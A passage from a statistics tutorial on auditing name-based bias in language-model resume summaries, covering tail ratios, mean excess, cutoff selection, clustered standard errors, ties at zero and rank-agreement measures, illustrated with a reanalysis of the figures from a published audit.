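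The count is also more precise than a tail ratio, because many more scores change than exceed the cutoff, and chance affects a larger count proportionally less.

A tail ratio with a cutoff of zero could give the same information. More than half of the agency differences between reruns are zero in all three open models, so the 50th percentile cutoff is zero. But the result depends on whether differences equal to the cutoff are counted. If only differences above zero count, the tail ratio is the ratio of the two shares of nonzero differences. If differences equal to the cutoff also count, as they appear to for Qwen's subjectivity scores, every comparison qualifies and the ratio is 1 by definition. A curve calculated that way would stay at 1 for low cutoffs and then jump, which looks just like a stretched tail.

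### Comparing quantiles

A fuller method compares the two distributions at many percentiles, or quantiles, instead of one. Statisticians call the result a shift function. Wilcox and Rousselet explain in *A Quantile Shift Approach to Main Effects and Interactions* that the aim is to learn how distributions differ in more detail than a single average allows.

Toschke, von Kries and colleagues (2008), in *Risk factors for childhood obesity*, used this approach on the body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared) of 4,884 children in Bavaria. They compared children with and without seven risk factors. Two of them show how the results can differ:

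| Percentile of BMI | Mother not overweight | Mother overweight | Breastfed | Formula-fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 14.1 | 14.6 | 14.1 | 14.3 |
| 50th | 14.9 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 15.1 |
| 75th | 16.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 16.4 |
| 95th | 18.6 | 22.7 | 18.3 | 19.7 |

Children with overweight mothers had higher BMIs at every percentile, especially at the top. Formula-fed children had almost the same BMIs as other children at the lower three percentiles but were 1.4 points higher at the 95th, which is an example of a stretched tail. Toschke and colleagues suggest that such a risk factor may affect only a susceptible minority of children, perhaps because of their genes or another exposure, and warn that a test of means could miss it. Their comparisons didn't adjust for other risk factors, so formula feeding itself may not be the cause.

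In a name audit, a susceptible minority would be a set of resumes whose summaries change a lot when the name changes. A stretched tail would be a good reason to look for such resumes.

*Greater male than female variability in regional brain structure across the lifespan* plots the gap between male and female quantiles after aligning the means. A flat line means that the two sexes have the same spread, and an upward slope means that males vary more. Absolute differences can't be negative, so the line also slopes upward when they all grow by the same percentage. If every difference grows by 20%, one of 0.05 gains 0.01 and one of 0.50 gains 0.10. The auditor should therefore divide the quantiles instead of subtracting them. Uniform growth then gives a flat line at 1.2, while a stretched tail gives a line that stays near 1 and turns upward at the end.

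Even the ratio of quantiles can mislead when most differences are zero. Gemma's subjectivity scores rarely change in reruns. The 95th percentile of the differences was 0.042 between reruns and 0.250 for the top pair of names, six times as large, but the mean absolute difference was only 1.90 times as large. The percentile rose more because, again, scores changed more often. Between reruns, the 95th percentile falls among the smallest changes. When about 10% of scores change, it falls near the middle of the changes, so it can rise sixfold even if the typical change is no larger.

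To avoid this, the auditor can first compare the shares of scores that changed, then compare quantiles among the changed scores only. The second comparison still has a weakness, because the two sets of changed scores don't come from the same resumes. If names enlarge the changes that would have happened anyway but also add many small ones, the overall mix of sizes might look the same.

### How far the extreme differences go beyond the cutoff

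A tail ratio counts how many differences exceed the cutoff but ignores by how much. The mean excess measures the second part. For a cutoff *u*, it is the average amount by which the differences above the cutoff exceed it:

e(u) = E[X − u | X > u]

Here X is the absolute difference. In the invented example with twenty differences of each kind, the cutoff was 0.20. One same-name difference (between reruns) exceeded it, at 0.45, so the mean excess was 0.25. Three across-group differences exceeded it, at 0.31, 0.36 and 0.52, and their mean excess was about 0.20. The tail ratio was 3, but the across-group differences above the cutoff did not exceed it by more, on average, than the same-name difference did.

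The mean excess can also show an effect that the tail ratio doesn't. In the stretched-tail example, the mean excess at the 90th percentile doubles, but the tail ratio there is exactly 1 because no difference crosses the cutoff.

How the mean excess changes as the cutoff rises depends on the shape of the tail. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) gives the two standard cases. For an exponential distribution, the mean excess is the same at every cutoff *u*. For a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with exponent α, it is *u* / (α − 1), which rises in a straight line as *u* increases.

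Nghiem and colleagues don't report mean excesses, but we can estimate them from the percentiles they do report. In an exponential tail, the mean excess equals the distance between two cutoffs divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of their tail rates. Llama's tail rate for reruns falls from 10% at 0.129 to 5% at 0.227 and 1% at 0.451. The estimates for the two intervals are 0.141 and 0.139, so the tail is nearly exponential over this range. For the top pair of names, the rate falls from 8.8% at 0.227 to 5% at 0.305, which also gives 0.139. Uniform growth by a factor of 1.74 would have raised the mean excess to about 0.24.

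The same calculation gives 0.158 for reruns and 0.165 for names in Gemma, and 0.146 for both in Qwen. These estimates use the same percentiles as the earlier predictions, so they aren't separate evidence. They also stop at the 95th percentile of the name differences, so they would not show a stretch confined to the most extreme 1% or 2%. Ruling one out would require the individual scores.

At such high cutoffs the mean excess becomes unreliable, because it may depend on a handful of observations. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* includes an example with 500 values from a lognormal distribution, whose tail is thinner than a power law's. Their mean excess rose in what looked like a straight line, as it would for a power law, and the paper estimates that telling the two apart takes more than 10,000 observations. When scores lie between 0 and 1, no difference can be larger than 1, so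 the mean excess has to shrink as the cutoff approaches that limit. A decline near the top therefore doesn't show that names have lost their effect. Comparing names with reruns at the same cutoff avoids this problem, since the limit applies to both.

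## Where should the cutoff for the tail be placed?

A low cutoff includes ordinary differences in the tail. Half of GPT-4o-mini's agency scores change by more than 0.03 when the same prompt runs again, so with a cutoff at the 50th percentile, a change of 0.04 would count as extreme. A high cutoff leaves so few cases that the result could be due to chance. No percentile avoids both problems, but an auditor can calculate how much each one reduces precision.

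### The error in a tail ratio

A tail rate is a proportion, so its standard error follows the usual formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for scores that are either 0 or 1:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the tail rate and *n* is the number of comparisons. Dividing by the same-name tail rate gives the standard error of the tail ratio. In the resume audit, Gemma has 29,164 comparisons for each pair of groups. If names have no effect, the tail rate at the 95th percentile is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.00128, so the standard error of the ratio is 0.00128 / 0.05 = 0.026. The same calculation gives these figures for other cutoffs:

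| Cutoff | Expected cases above it | Standard error of a ratio near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 14,582 | 0.006 |
| 90th | 2,916 | 0.018 |
| 95th | 1,458 | 0.026 |
| 99th | 292 | 0.058 |
| 99.9th | 29 | 0.185 |

For high cutoffs, the error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of cases, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. The usual interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate is also unreliable with only 29 cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, warns against such intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

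The figures in the table leave out the error in the baseline, which is estimated from 116,656 reruns. Including that error raises the figure of 0.026 to 0.029 and the figure of 0.058 to 0.065. All 28 pairs of groups share this baseline, so an error in it moves their ratios up or down together.

A small baseline causes a more serious problem. Zhang, Zwiers and Hegerl (2008), in *The influences of data precision on the calculation of temperature percentile indices*, note that climate researchers who estimate a percentile from one period find too many extremes in other periods, even if the estimate is unbiased. The same happens when an auditor estimates a cutoff from reruns and applies it to name changes. With twenty reruns, the cutoff is the 19th smallest difference, and one rerun in twenty exceeds it. But a new difference from the same continuous distribution would exceed it on average 2/21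 (9.5%) of the time, so the expected tail ratio is 1.9 even if names have no effect. The ratio falls to 1.19 with 100 reruns and 1.02 with 1,000. An auditor can remove most of this bias by setting the cutoff with half of the resumes and measuring both tail rates on the other half.

### Resampling by resume

The comparisons in the resume audit aren't independent. Most of the 1,073 career histories appear in five versions, each with three job postings and two runs, so each history supplies about 27 comparisons for a given pair of groups. If some histories tend to produce larger differences than others, those 27 comparisons contain less information than 27 from separate histories.

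The design effect measures the loss. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here *m* is the average number of comparisons per history, and ρ is the correlation between comparisons from the same history. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of DEFF. With *m* = 27 and ρ = 0.1, DEFF is 3.6, so the standard error at the 95th percentile nearly doubles, from 0.026 to about 0.05.

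Nghiem and colleagues don't report ρ for tail events, but corrections of this size are common. On three tests of language models, Miller found that accounting for related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05. The 1.9 came from a math test that repeats each question in several languages, much as the resume audit repeats each career history.

Clustering can't explain the high ratios of the three open models. Even if all 27 comparisons from a history always agreed, Gemma's top ratio of 1.93 would have a standard error of about 0.18 and would still be five standard errors above 1. The top ratios for Llama and Qwen would be more than three standard errors above 1. GPT-4o-mini's top ratio of 1.06 would be about one standard error above 1 if clustering doubled its standard error.

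The auditor can use a bootstrap to get an interval without estimating ρ. In each repetition, the auditor draws 1,073 career histories at random with replacement, keeps every version, posting, run and name belonging to each, and recalculates the cutoff and all 28 ratios. After a thousand repetitions, the interval for each ratio is the range covered by the middle 95% of its values. Drawing individual comparisons instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. Drawing the five versions of a history separately would also make it too narrow, but by less.

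The number of resumes therefore matters more than the number of outputs. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual corrections to work. An audit of 20 resumes has only 20 clusters, even with 500 names on each resume.

### How extreme value statistics chooses a threshold

Researchers who study floods and heavy rainfall face the same trade-off, but they usually want to estimate the probability of events larger than any in their data. Their main tool is the generalized Pareto distribution. For most distributions, it approximates the amount by which values exceed a high threshold *u*:

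P(X − u > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, zero gives an exponential one, and a negative ξ means values have an upper limit.

If this distribution holds above *u*, it also holds above any higher threshold *v*, with the same shape. For ξ below 1, the mean excess at *v* is

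e(v) = (σ + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ)

which is a straight line in *v*. In a mean-excess plot, the analyst therefore looks for the lowest threshold above which the line is roughly straight. A parameter stability plot shows the estimate of ξ at each threshold instead, and the analyst looks for the point above which it stays level, within its margin of error.

*A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) points out that both plots require judgment. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) includes stability plots for simulated data with a known threshold. Even these were hard to read, especially with a small sample, and the chosen threshold could depend on which candidates the analyst had tried.

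The mean excesses estimated from the published percentiles give a very rough plot of this kind for agency scores between reruns. Qwen's estimate is 0.145 between the 90th and 95th percentiles and 0.146 between the 95th and 99th. Its line is as level as Llama's, so an exponential model would probably work for both from the 90th percentile up. Gemma's estimate rises from 0.140 to 0.158, and GPT-4o-mini's falls from 0.135 to 0.120. But each model has only two points, which always lie on a straight line, so a proper check would need the individual scores.

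Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 methods and find none entirely satisfactory. They tried most of them on 3,311 daily rainfall totals from Padua. One family of methods chose thresholds from 13.6 to 53.1 millimeters, leaving from 663 down to 34 days to analyze, but the resulting estimates of a once-in-a-century daily total ranged only from 108 to 125 millimeters. A second family, most of which assume a power-law tail, gave estimates from 48 to 348 millimeters. In this example, the assumption about the tail's shape affected the estimates more than the threshold did.

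They add that in most data, ordinary values shade gradually into extreme ones, so there is no "correct threshold". They also reject always using the same percentage of the data, and recommend a smaller percentage for larger samples, as long as about 20 cases remain in the tail.

An auditor who only wants a tail ratio doesn't need the generalized Pareto distribution, because the ratio compares two counts and is valid at any cutoff. But 20 expected cases would be far too few, since the standard error would be about 0.22. The plots are useful when an auditor wants to extrapolate, for example to estimate the largest difference among a million applicants from a test of ten thousand.

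### When most differences are zero

Percentile cutoffs can coincide when many scores don't change between reruns. In Gemma's subjectivity scores, 94.8% of the differences between reruns are zero, so the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles are all zero and give the same test. The 95th percentile, 0.042, gives nearly the same test, because at most 0.2% of the differences lie between zero and 0.042. Of the five cutoffs that Nghiem and colleagues tried, only the 99th percentile, 0.633, gives a clearly separate test for this score.

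The result at a cutoff of zero also depends on the counting rule. Suppose that 52 of 1,000 reruns and 100 of 1,000 name changes alter the score, and that 50 and 98 of these changes are above the 95th percentile of the rerun differences. One further rerun difference falls exactly on that percentile. An auditor could calculate the tail ratio in three ways:

| Cutoff | Counting differences above it | Counting differences at or above it | Counting those above it, but assuming the rerun rate |
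|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile (zero) | 1.92 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 75th (zero) | 1.92 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 90th (zero) | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95th (above zero) | 1.96 | 1.92 | 1.96 |

At a cutoff of zero, the first two results are 100/52 and 1,000/1,000. The last column divides by 50%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the rates the percentiles would imply if there were no ties. The values in that column rise steeply toward the tail, although the data contain no such pattern.

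Ties cause similar trouble in weather records. Zhang and colleagues examined temperatures from the Marshall Islands that had only eight distinct values because the archive rounded them to whole degrees Fahrenheit. They found that 5.9% of days were above the estimated 90th percentile and 15.9% were at or above it, when both figures should have been 10%. Adding a small random number to each temperature solved the problem.

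Breaking ties with random numbers could help when the tied value isn't zero, as in Qwen's subjectivity scores, but it isn't suitable for zeros. Rounding temperatures hides real differences between days, whereas two identical summaries really do have the same score. Random numbers would make some unchanged summaries count as extreme.

As with quantiles, it is better to treat the share of changed scores separately and set percentile cutoffs using only the scores that changed. Otherwise, the "top 5%" covers about 96% of the changes in Gemma's subjectivity score between reruns, but only the largest 14% of the changes in GPT-4o-mini's.

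### Percentiles and fixed cutoffs

A percentile cutoff adapts to each model, which makes rates comparable but hides the absolute size of differences. The 95th percentile for subjectivity is 0.042 for Gemma and 0.600 for GPT-4o-mini, so a difference of 0.3 is in the tail for Gemma but not for GPT-4o-mini, even if both summaries would affect a recruiter the same way.

Climate researchers use both fixed and percentile cutoffs. Zhang, Alexander and colleagues (2011), in *Indices for monitoring changes in extremes*, explain that fixed cutoffs may suit many studies of impacts best. For growing seasons, the cutoff can depend on the plant, because plants begin to grow at different temperatures. But a fixed cutoff can be a poor measure of unusual weather. A day that reaches 25 °C is warm where summer days average 18 °C and cool where they average 35 °C. Percentiles calculated for each place identify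 unusual days in both.

Applying one fixed cutoff to the resume audit changes the comparison between models. The table shows how often agency scores differ by more than 0.30, between reruns and for each model's pair of groups with the highest tail ratio. These are estimates that assume an exponential tail around the published percentiles:

| Model | 95th percentile of reruns | Reruns above 0.30 | Name changes above 0.30 |
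|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.169 | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama | 0.227 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Qwen | 0.282 | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.327 | 6.1% | 6.5% |

Gemma still has the highest ratio, about 2, but it has the fewest large differences. Changing the name adds a little over 2 large differences per 100 comparisons in each of the three open models, so Gemma's ratio is higher mainly because its reruns are more consistent. For GPT-4o-mini, the increase is only about 0.4 per 100, so nearly all of its large differences would occur without a name change.

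An auditor should therefore report both the difference between the two rates and their ratio. The ratio shows how much a name change multiplies the risk of a large difference, while the difference in rates shows how many more applicants it might affect.

The choice of 0.30 is arbitrary, because nobody has shown that a recruiter reacts to a gap of that size in a classifier's score. A fixed cutoff makes more sense when crossing it has a consequence. In a simulation of hiring decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had language models rate applicants' fit from 1 to 10. They counted gaps of at least two points, and also cases where some versions of an applicant reached a rating of 6 and others didn't.

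These two rules measure different things, so the right cutoff depends on how the employer uses the score. If the employer interviews everyone rated 6 or higher, the one-point gap between 5 and 6 changes the decision, but the three-point gap between 7 and 10 does not. The gap between 7 and 10 could matter more if the employer ranks applicants instead.

With either rule, the auditor still needs reruns as a baseline.

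### One baseline or several

Nghiem and colleagues pool reruns from all eight names to set one cutoff for each model and score. The alternative is a separate cutoff for each group, which matters if the model's outputs are less consistent for some groups than for others.

Suppose that reruns give normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.05 under A names and 0.15 under B names. If both groups have the same number of reruns, the 95th percentile of the pooled absolute differences between pairs of reruns is about 0.35. Almost no A pairs differ by that much, but 10% of B pairs do. With separate cutoffs of 0.14 for A and 0.42 for B, 5% of the pairs in each group count as extreme, so the results no longer show that scores vary more under B names. A difference of 0.20 would then count as extreme for an applicant with an A name but not for one with a B name.

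Separate cutoffs make more sense for fitting a tail distribution to each group. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2025) used cutoffs of 0.12 for white people and 0.20 for Black people in one test, so that 50 cases exceeded each. Because the samples differed in size, those cases were the top 0.2% for white people and the top 1.6% for Black people, so the cutoffs do not mark equally rare events.

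A tail ratio is better with one pooled cutoff and each group's rerun rate reported at that cutoff. The baseline for a pair of groups should then be the average of their two rates, not the rate for all eight groups. Otherwise, a group with inconsistent reruns could have high ratios in all its pairs, even if changing the name added nothing. Hispanic female names have the highest average agency ratio in Gemma and Qwen, and inconsistent reruns can't be ruled out as the explanation because the published tables don't give rerun rates by group.

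Even with the right baseline, the ratio can miss unequal consistency. In the example, an A output and a B output differ by more than 0.35 only 2.7% of the time, compared with an average of 5% for reruns. The resulting ratio of about 0.55 looks reassuring, but B applicants get much less consistent scores, as the separate rerun rates of 0% for A and 10% for B show.

### Fixing the cutoffs in advance

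An auditor who tries many cutoffs and reports the most striking one will often find a disparity by chance. Four models, two scores, 28 pairs of groups and five cutoffs give 1,120 ratios to choose from. The auditor can prevent this by making the main decisions from reruns alone, before looking at any comparison between names:

1. Set aside some of the resumes and run each of their prompts twice. Record the share of differences that are zero, the main percentiles of the rest, and each group's results.
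2. Choose one main cutoff. Use a fixed value if it marks a known consequence, such as losing an interview. Otherwise, use the highest percentile that leaves enough cases. A standard error of 0.05 takes about 400 expected cases for each pair of groups, multiplied by the design effect.
3. Choose one lower and one higher cutoff as checks, and drop any that coincide with another. If most differences are zero, make the share of changed scores a separate result.
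4. Write down whether differences equal to the cutoff count, which reruns form the baseline, and how the bootstrap will group the resumes. Choose a correction for the number of comparisons too. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies its corrections to every comparison, including those an analyst might prefer not to report.
5. Publish this plan with a date, then compare the names on the remaining resumes and measure the rerun rate on those same resumes.
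6. For every planned cutoff, report its value in score units, the number of differences above it and exactly equal to it, both tail rates, their ratio and difference, and the intervals. Label any cutoff added later as exploratory.

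## Does the ranking of group pairs survive a different cutoff?

An audit of eight groups produces 28 tail ratios, one for each pair of groups. Nghiem and colleagues list the ten highest for each model and note that Hispanic and Asian names appear repeatedly among them. That finding depends on the order of the ratios, which a different cutoff could change even if every ratio stayed above 1. They therefore ranked the pairs at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles and measured how well the three rankings agreed.

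### Measuring agreement between rankings

Here is an invented example with six pairs of groups, labeled P to U:

| Pair | Ratio at 90th percentile | Rank | Ratio at 99th percentile | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.60 | 1 | 1.90 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1.55 | 2 | 1.50 | 4 | 2 |
| R | 1.50 | 3 | 2.10 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 1.40 | 4 | 1.80 | 3 | 1 |
| T | 1.30 | 5 | 1.40 | 6 | 1 |
| U | 1.20 | 6 | 1.45 | 5 | 1 |

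Spearman's rank correlation is an ordinary correlation calculated from the ranks instead of the ratios. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, it simplifies to

rₛ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. The squared differences in the table add up to 12, so rₛ = 1 − 72/210 = 0.66. If several items tie, each gets the average of the places they occupy together, and the auditor has to calculate the correlation in full.

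The top-k overlap is the number of items that appear in the first *k* places of both rankings. In the example, the top three are P, Q and R at one cutoff and R, P and S at the other, so the overlap is 2. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists, here 2/4 = 0.5. When both lists have *k* items and share *m*, it equals *m* / (2*k* − *m*), so it only puts the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1.

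Spearman's correlation uses the whole ranking and gives a swap at the bottom as much weight as a swap at the top. The overlap depends only on which group pairs are in the top *k*, not on their order.

### The published results

Nghiem and colleagues report both measures for each two of the three cutoffs:

| Model | Percentiles compared | Agency correlation | Agency pairs shared by both top tens | Subjectivity correlation | Subjectivity pairs shared by both top tens |
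|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 90th, 95th | 0.99 | 10 | 0.92 | 4 |
| | 95th, 99th | 0.89 | 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| | 90th, 99th | 0.89 | 8 | 0.93 | 3 |
| Llama | 90th, 95th | 0.99 | 9 | 0.99 | 10 |
| | 95th, 99th | 0.97 | 8 | 0.92 | 10 |
| | 90th, 99th | 0.97 | 9 | 0.91 | 10 |
| Qwen | 90th, 95th | 0.99 | 9 | 0.99 | 9 |
| | 95th, 99th | 0.86 | 8 | 0.91 | 9 |
| | 90th, 99th | 0.82 | 8 | 0.90 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90th, 95th | 0.49 | 3 | 0.72 | 8 |
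| | 95th, 99th | 0.22 | 3 | 0.52 | 5 |
| | 90th, 99th | 0.30 | 5 | 0.30 | 5 |

Two random selections of ten pairs from 28 share 3.6 pairs on average (10 × 10 / 28), a Jaccard similarity of about 0.22. They share five or more pairs about 22% of the time, but eight or more only about once in 1,900 tries. GPT-4o-mini's agency overlaps of 3, 3 and 5 are therefore what random lists would produce, while those of the three open models are far above chance.

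GPT-4o-mini's ratios are too close together to rank. Its ten highest agency ratios run from 1.038 to 1.060, a range of 0.022, which is smaller than the standard error of a single ratio (at least 0.026). The top ten span 0.20 for Llama, 0.12 for Gemma and 0.10 for Qwen. Nghiem and colleagues say that small changes in the cutoff can reshuffle GPT-4o-mini's weak signals, but the results are equally consistent with there being no signal.

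Comparing the lists for the two scores leads to the same conclusion. At the 95th percentile, the top-ten lists for agency and subjectivity share nine pairs in Gemma, nine in Llama and all ten in Qwen, but only two in GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's two lists agree no better than random ones even though, as in the open models, both scores come from the same sentences, so scoring the same sentences may not by itself explain the open models' agreement.

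### Why nested tails agree

Some agreement between cutoffs is inevitable, because every difference above the 99th percentile is also above the 95th and the 90th. A pair that by chance has a few extra differences in the top 1% will also have them in the top 5% and top 10%. GPT-4o-mini's correlations are all positive, but for this reason they may not mean that its ranking is even partly stable.

We can calculate how much agreement this produces when all 28 pairs have the same true ratio. Let *a* be the share of differences above the looser cutoff and *b* the share above the stricter one. For a single comparison, let A be 1 if the difference exceeds the looser cutoff and 0 otherwise, and define B in the same way for the stricter cutoff. B can be 1 only if A is also 1, so the product AB has a mean of *b*, and the covariance is *b* − *ab* = *b*(1 − *a*). The variances are *a*(1 − *a*) and *b*(1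 − *b*). The correlation is therefore

b(1 − a) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)) = √(b(1 − a) / (a(1 − b)))

Adding up many independent comparisons doesn't change this value, so it also applies to the two tail rates of a pair. For the 90th and 95th percentiles, *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.05, so the value is √(0.045/0.095) = 0.69.

| Percentiles compared | Correlation expected from noise | GPT-4o-mini, agency | GPT-4o-mini, subjectivity |
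|---|---|---|---|
| 90th, 95th | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 95th, 99th | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 90th, 99th | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Spearman's correlation would average slightly less, at 0.67, 0.42 and 0.29 for normally distributed noise. With only 28 pairs, individual results would typically differ from these averages by 0.1 to 0.2. None of GPT-4o-mini's six correlations is clearly higher than noise would produce, including the 0.72, which seems high compared with zero.

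Nesting also raises the overlap. Under the same assumptions, two noisy top tens would share an average of about 6.6 pairs for the 90th and 95th percentiles, 5.4 for the 95th and 99th, and 4.8 for the 90th and 99th. GPT-4o-mini's agency overlaps of 3, 3 and 5 are mostly lower than these averages. One reason may be that the 28 pairs come from only eight groups. A few unusual summaries for one group's names affect seven ratios at once, so the list can change more by chance than it could if the pairs were independent. Nine of GPT-4o-mini's ten highest agency pairs include Asian male names, Hispanic female names or both.

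The open models' agency correlations, from 0.82 to 0.99, are well above the noise values. Noise may also explain why they fall somewhat at the 99th percentile. The stricter cutoff leaves a fifth as many expected cases, so Gemma's ratios there have a standard error of about 0.08, compared with a spread of at least 0.15 among its 28 ratios at the 95th. Even if the true order were identical at both cutoffs, noise would reduce the correlation to about 0.9, and the published value is 0.89.

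An auditor can remove the built-in agreement by using bands that don't overlap. One ranking would use the share of differences that fall between the 90th and 95th percentiles, and the other would use the share above the 95th. Under pure noise, the expected correlation between the two rankings is about −0.05, because a difference that falls in one band can't also fall in the other.

A stable ranking also doesn't show that the effect of names is concentrated in the extremes. If a new name makes score changes more frequent without making them larger, as the published figures suggest, each pair has about the same ratio at every cutoff. The rankings at different cutoffs would then differ only by chance. Ranking the pairs by the share of scores that change at all should give a similar order with less noise.

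### How overlap limits correlation

The correlation and the overlap can differ, but only within limits. Suppose *L* of the top *k* pairs drop out and *L* others replace them. The smallest possible rearrangement swaps the pairs in the last *L* places of the top *k* with those in the *L* places just below. In any other arrangement, the departing pairs fall by at least *L* places on average, and the new pairs rise by at least *L* on average.

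A sum of squares with a given average is smallest when all the values are equal. With 2*L* pairs moving *L* places each, the squared differences add up to at least 2*L* × *L*² = 2*L*³. Putting this into Spearman's formula gives a limit that holds when there are no ties:

rₛ ≤ 1 − 12L³ / (n(n² − 1))

With 28 pairs, the denominator is 21,924. If the two top tens share eight pairs, *L* is 2 and the correlation can be at most 0.996. The maximum falls to 0.88 if they share four pairs and to 0.81 if they share three.

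Two of the published results, both for Gemma's subjectivity scores, exceed the limit. The rankings at the 90th and 95th percentiles have a reported correlation of 0.92 but share only four of their top ten pairs. For the 90th and 99th percentiles, the correlation is 0.93 and the overlap is three. Unless these figures contain an error, either the rankings include ties or the correlations and overlaps come from different rankings. Nghiem and colleagues mention Gemma's low Jaccard values as the one exception to their conclusion about robustness but don't explain them.

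Both results involve the 90th percentile, where Gemma's subjectivity cutoff is zero, so it matters whether differences equal to the cutoff are counted. If only differences above zero counted, the top tens at the 90th and 95th percentiles should be nearly identical. If zeros counted too, all 28 ratios would be 1, and the top ten would be whichever pairs the software listed first. Such an arbitrary list would share 3.6 pairs on average with any other top ten, which is consistent with the reported 4 and 3. But a correlation can't be calculated when every pair in one ranking is tied, so the two tables may use different counting rules. The published figures can't confirm this.

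### Kendall's measures and rank-biased overlap

Kendall's τ is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023, *A Discrimination Report Card*). The six items in the example form 15 pairs. The rankings agree on 11 and disagree on 4, so τ = 7/15 = 0.47. Spearman's coefficient for the same data is 0.66, so the two values aren't interchangeable. τ is easier to interpret, since a value of 0.47 means that the rankings agree on 73% of the pairs.

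Kendall's W summarizes any number of rankings at once. It runs from 0 to 1 and, without ties, depends only on the average Spearman correlation between the rankings:

W = (1 + (m − 1) × average rₛ) / m

where *m* is the number of rankings. Unrelated rankings have an average correlation of 0, so W averages 1/*m* instead of 0. For agency at the three cutoffs, the published correlations give W = 0.98 for Llama, 0.95 for Gemma, 0.93 for Qwen and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The last value is well above 1/3, but nested tails would give about 0.65 from noise alone.

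Neither of Kendall's measures puts extra weight on the top of the list, where an audit's readers are likely to look. Rank-biased overlap does. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give the formula

RBO = ((1 − p) / p) × Σ A_d p^d

Here A_d is the share of the first *d* items that the two lists have in common, and the sum runs over every depth *d*. The parameter *p*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weights fall. In the six-item example, the agreement at successive depths is 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 4/5 and 1, and it remains 1 because both lists contain the same items. The result is 0.33 with *p* = 0.5, which puts most of the weight on the first two places, and 0.81 with *p* = 0.9. An auditor therefore has to fix *p* before seeing the results. For 28 pairs, 0.9 is a reasonable choice, since it puts about 86% of the weight on the first ten places.

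Software that stops the sum at the end of the list can give much lower values. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of brands and sources in AI search results, notes that two identical five-item lists score only 0.41 this way when *p* is 0.9.

Ties cause the opposite problem when the method of breaking them makes two rankings look more similar than they are. Corsi and Urbano found this when they compared rankings that search engines had submitted to a research competition, in which an average of 26% of the documents had tied scores. Breaking the ties by document number put tied documents in the same order in both rankings. A bias audit that sorts tied group pairs alphabetically would have the same problem. An auditor can instead average the similarity score over every possible order of the tied pairs, and Corsi and Urbano derive a formula that does this without listing all the orders.

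### Testing the ranking on separate data

All of these measures compare rankings that come from the same summaries, so they can't show whether new summaries would produce the same order. For a stronger check, the auditor randomly splits the 1,073 career histories in half, keeping every version of a history in the same half, and ranks the 28 pairs separately in each. Nesting has no effect because no difference counts toward both rankings. If the true ratios were all equal, the correlation between the two rankings would average zero.

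To test whether the ranking depends on the cutoff, the auditor can rank the group pairs at the 90th percentile in one half of the data and at the 99th in the other, then correlate the two rankings. This correlation will be below 1 even if the true order is the same, because each half is noisy. To correct for the noise, the auditor can divide it by the square root of the product of two other correlations, one between the halves when both use the 90th percentile and one when both use the 99th. A result close to 1 means that the rankings at the two cutoffs agree as closely as the noise allows. The correction is unreliable if either of these two correlations is near zero, as both might be for GPT-4o-mini.

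The correlation *r* between rankings from two halves of the data at the same cutoff understates the reliability of the full ranking, because each half's ranking uses only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the full ranking's reliability as 2*r* / (1 + *r*). If *r* is 0.80, for example, the estimate is about 0.89.

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) applied this check to ten tests of occupational gender bias, each with 12 to 40 items, on ten recent models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Only two tests ranked the models with even moderate reliability (0.57 and 0.56). Several others had reliabilities near zero or below, which means that the two halves of the test ranked the models in unrelated or opposite orders. According to the formula, a 12-item hiring test would need about 38 items to reach a reliability of 0.8, and BiasLab,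 a 32-item test with a reliability of 0.11, would need about 1,000.

Each of the three open models wrote its own resume summaries, so they provide somewhat separate data. At the 95th percentile, Gemma and Qwen share nine of their top ten agency pairs, Llama and Qwen share eight, and Gemma and Llama share seven. Random lists would share seven or more less than 1% of the time. This agreement between models is better evidence of a real pattern than the agreement between cutoffs, because chance variation in one model's summaries can't affect another's. It could still result from the shared setup, since the models received the same names and resumes and ran on the same kind of local server. GPT-4o-mini shares five or six pairs with each of the others, which is not far above chance.

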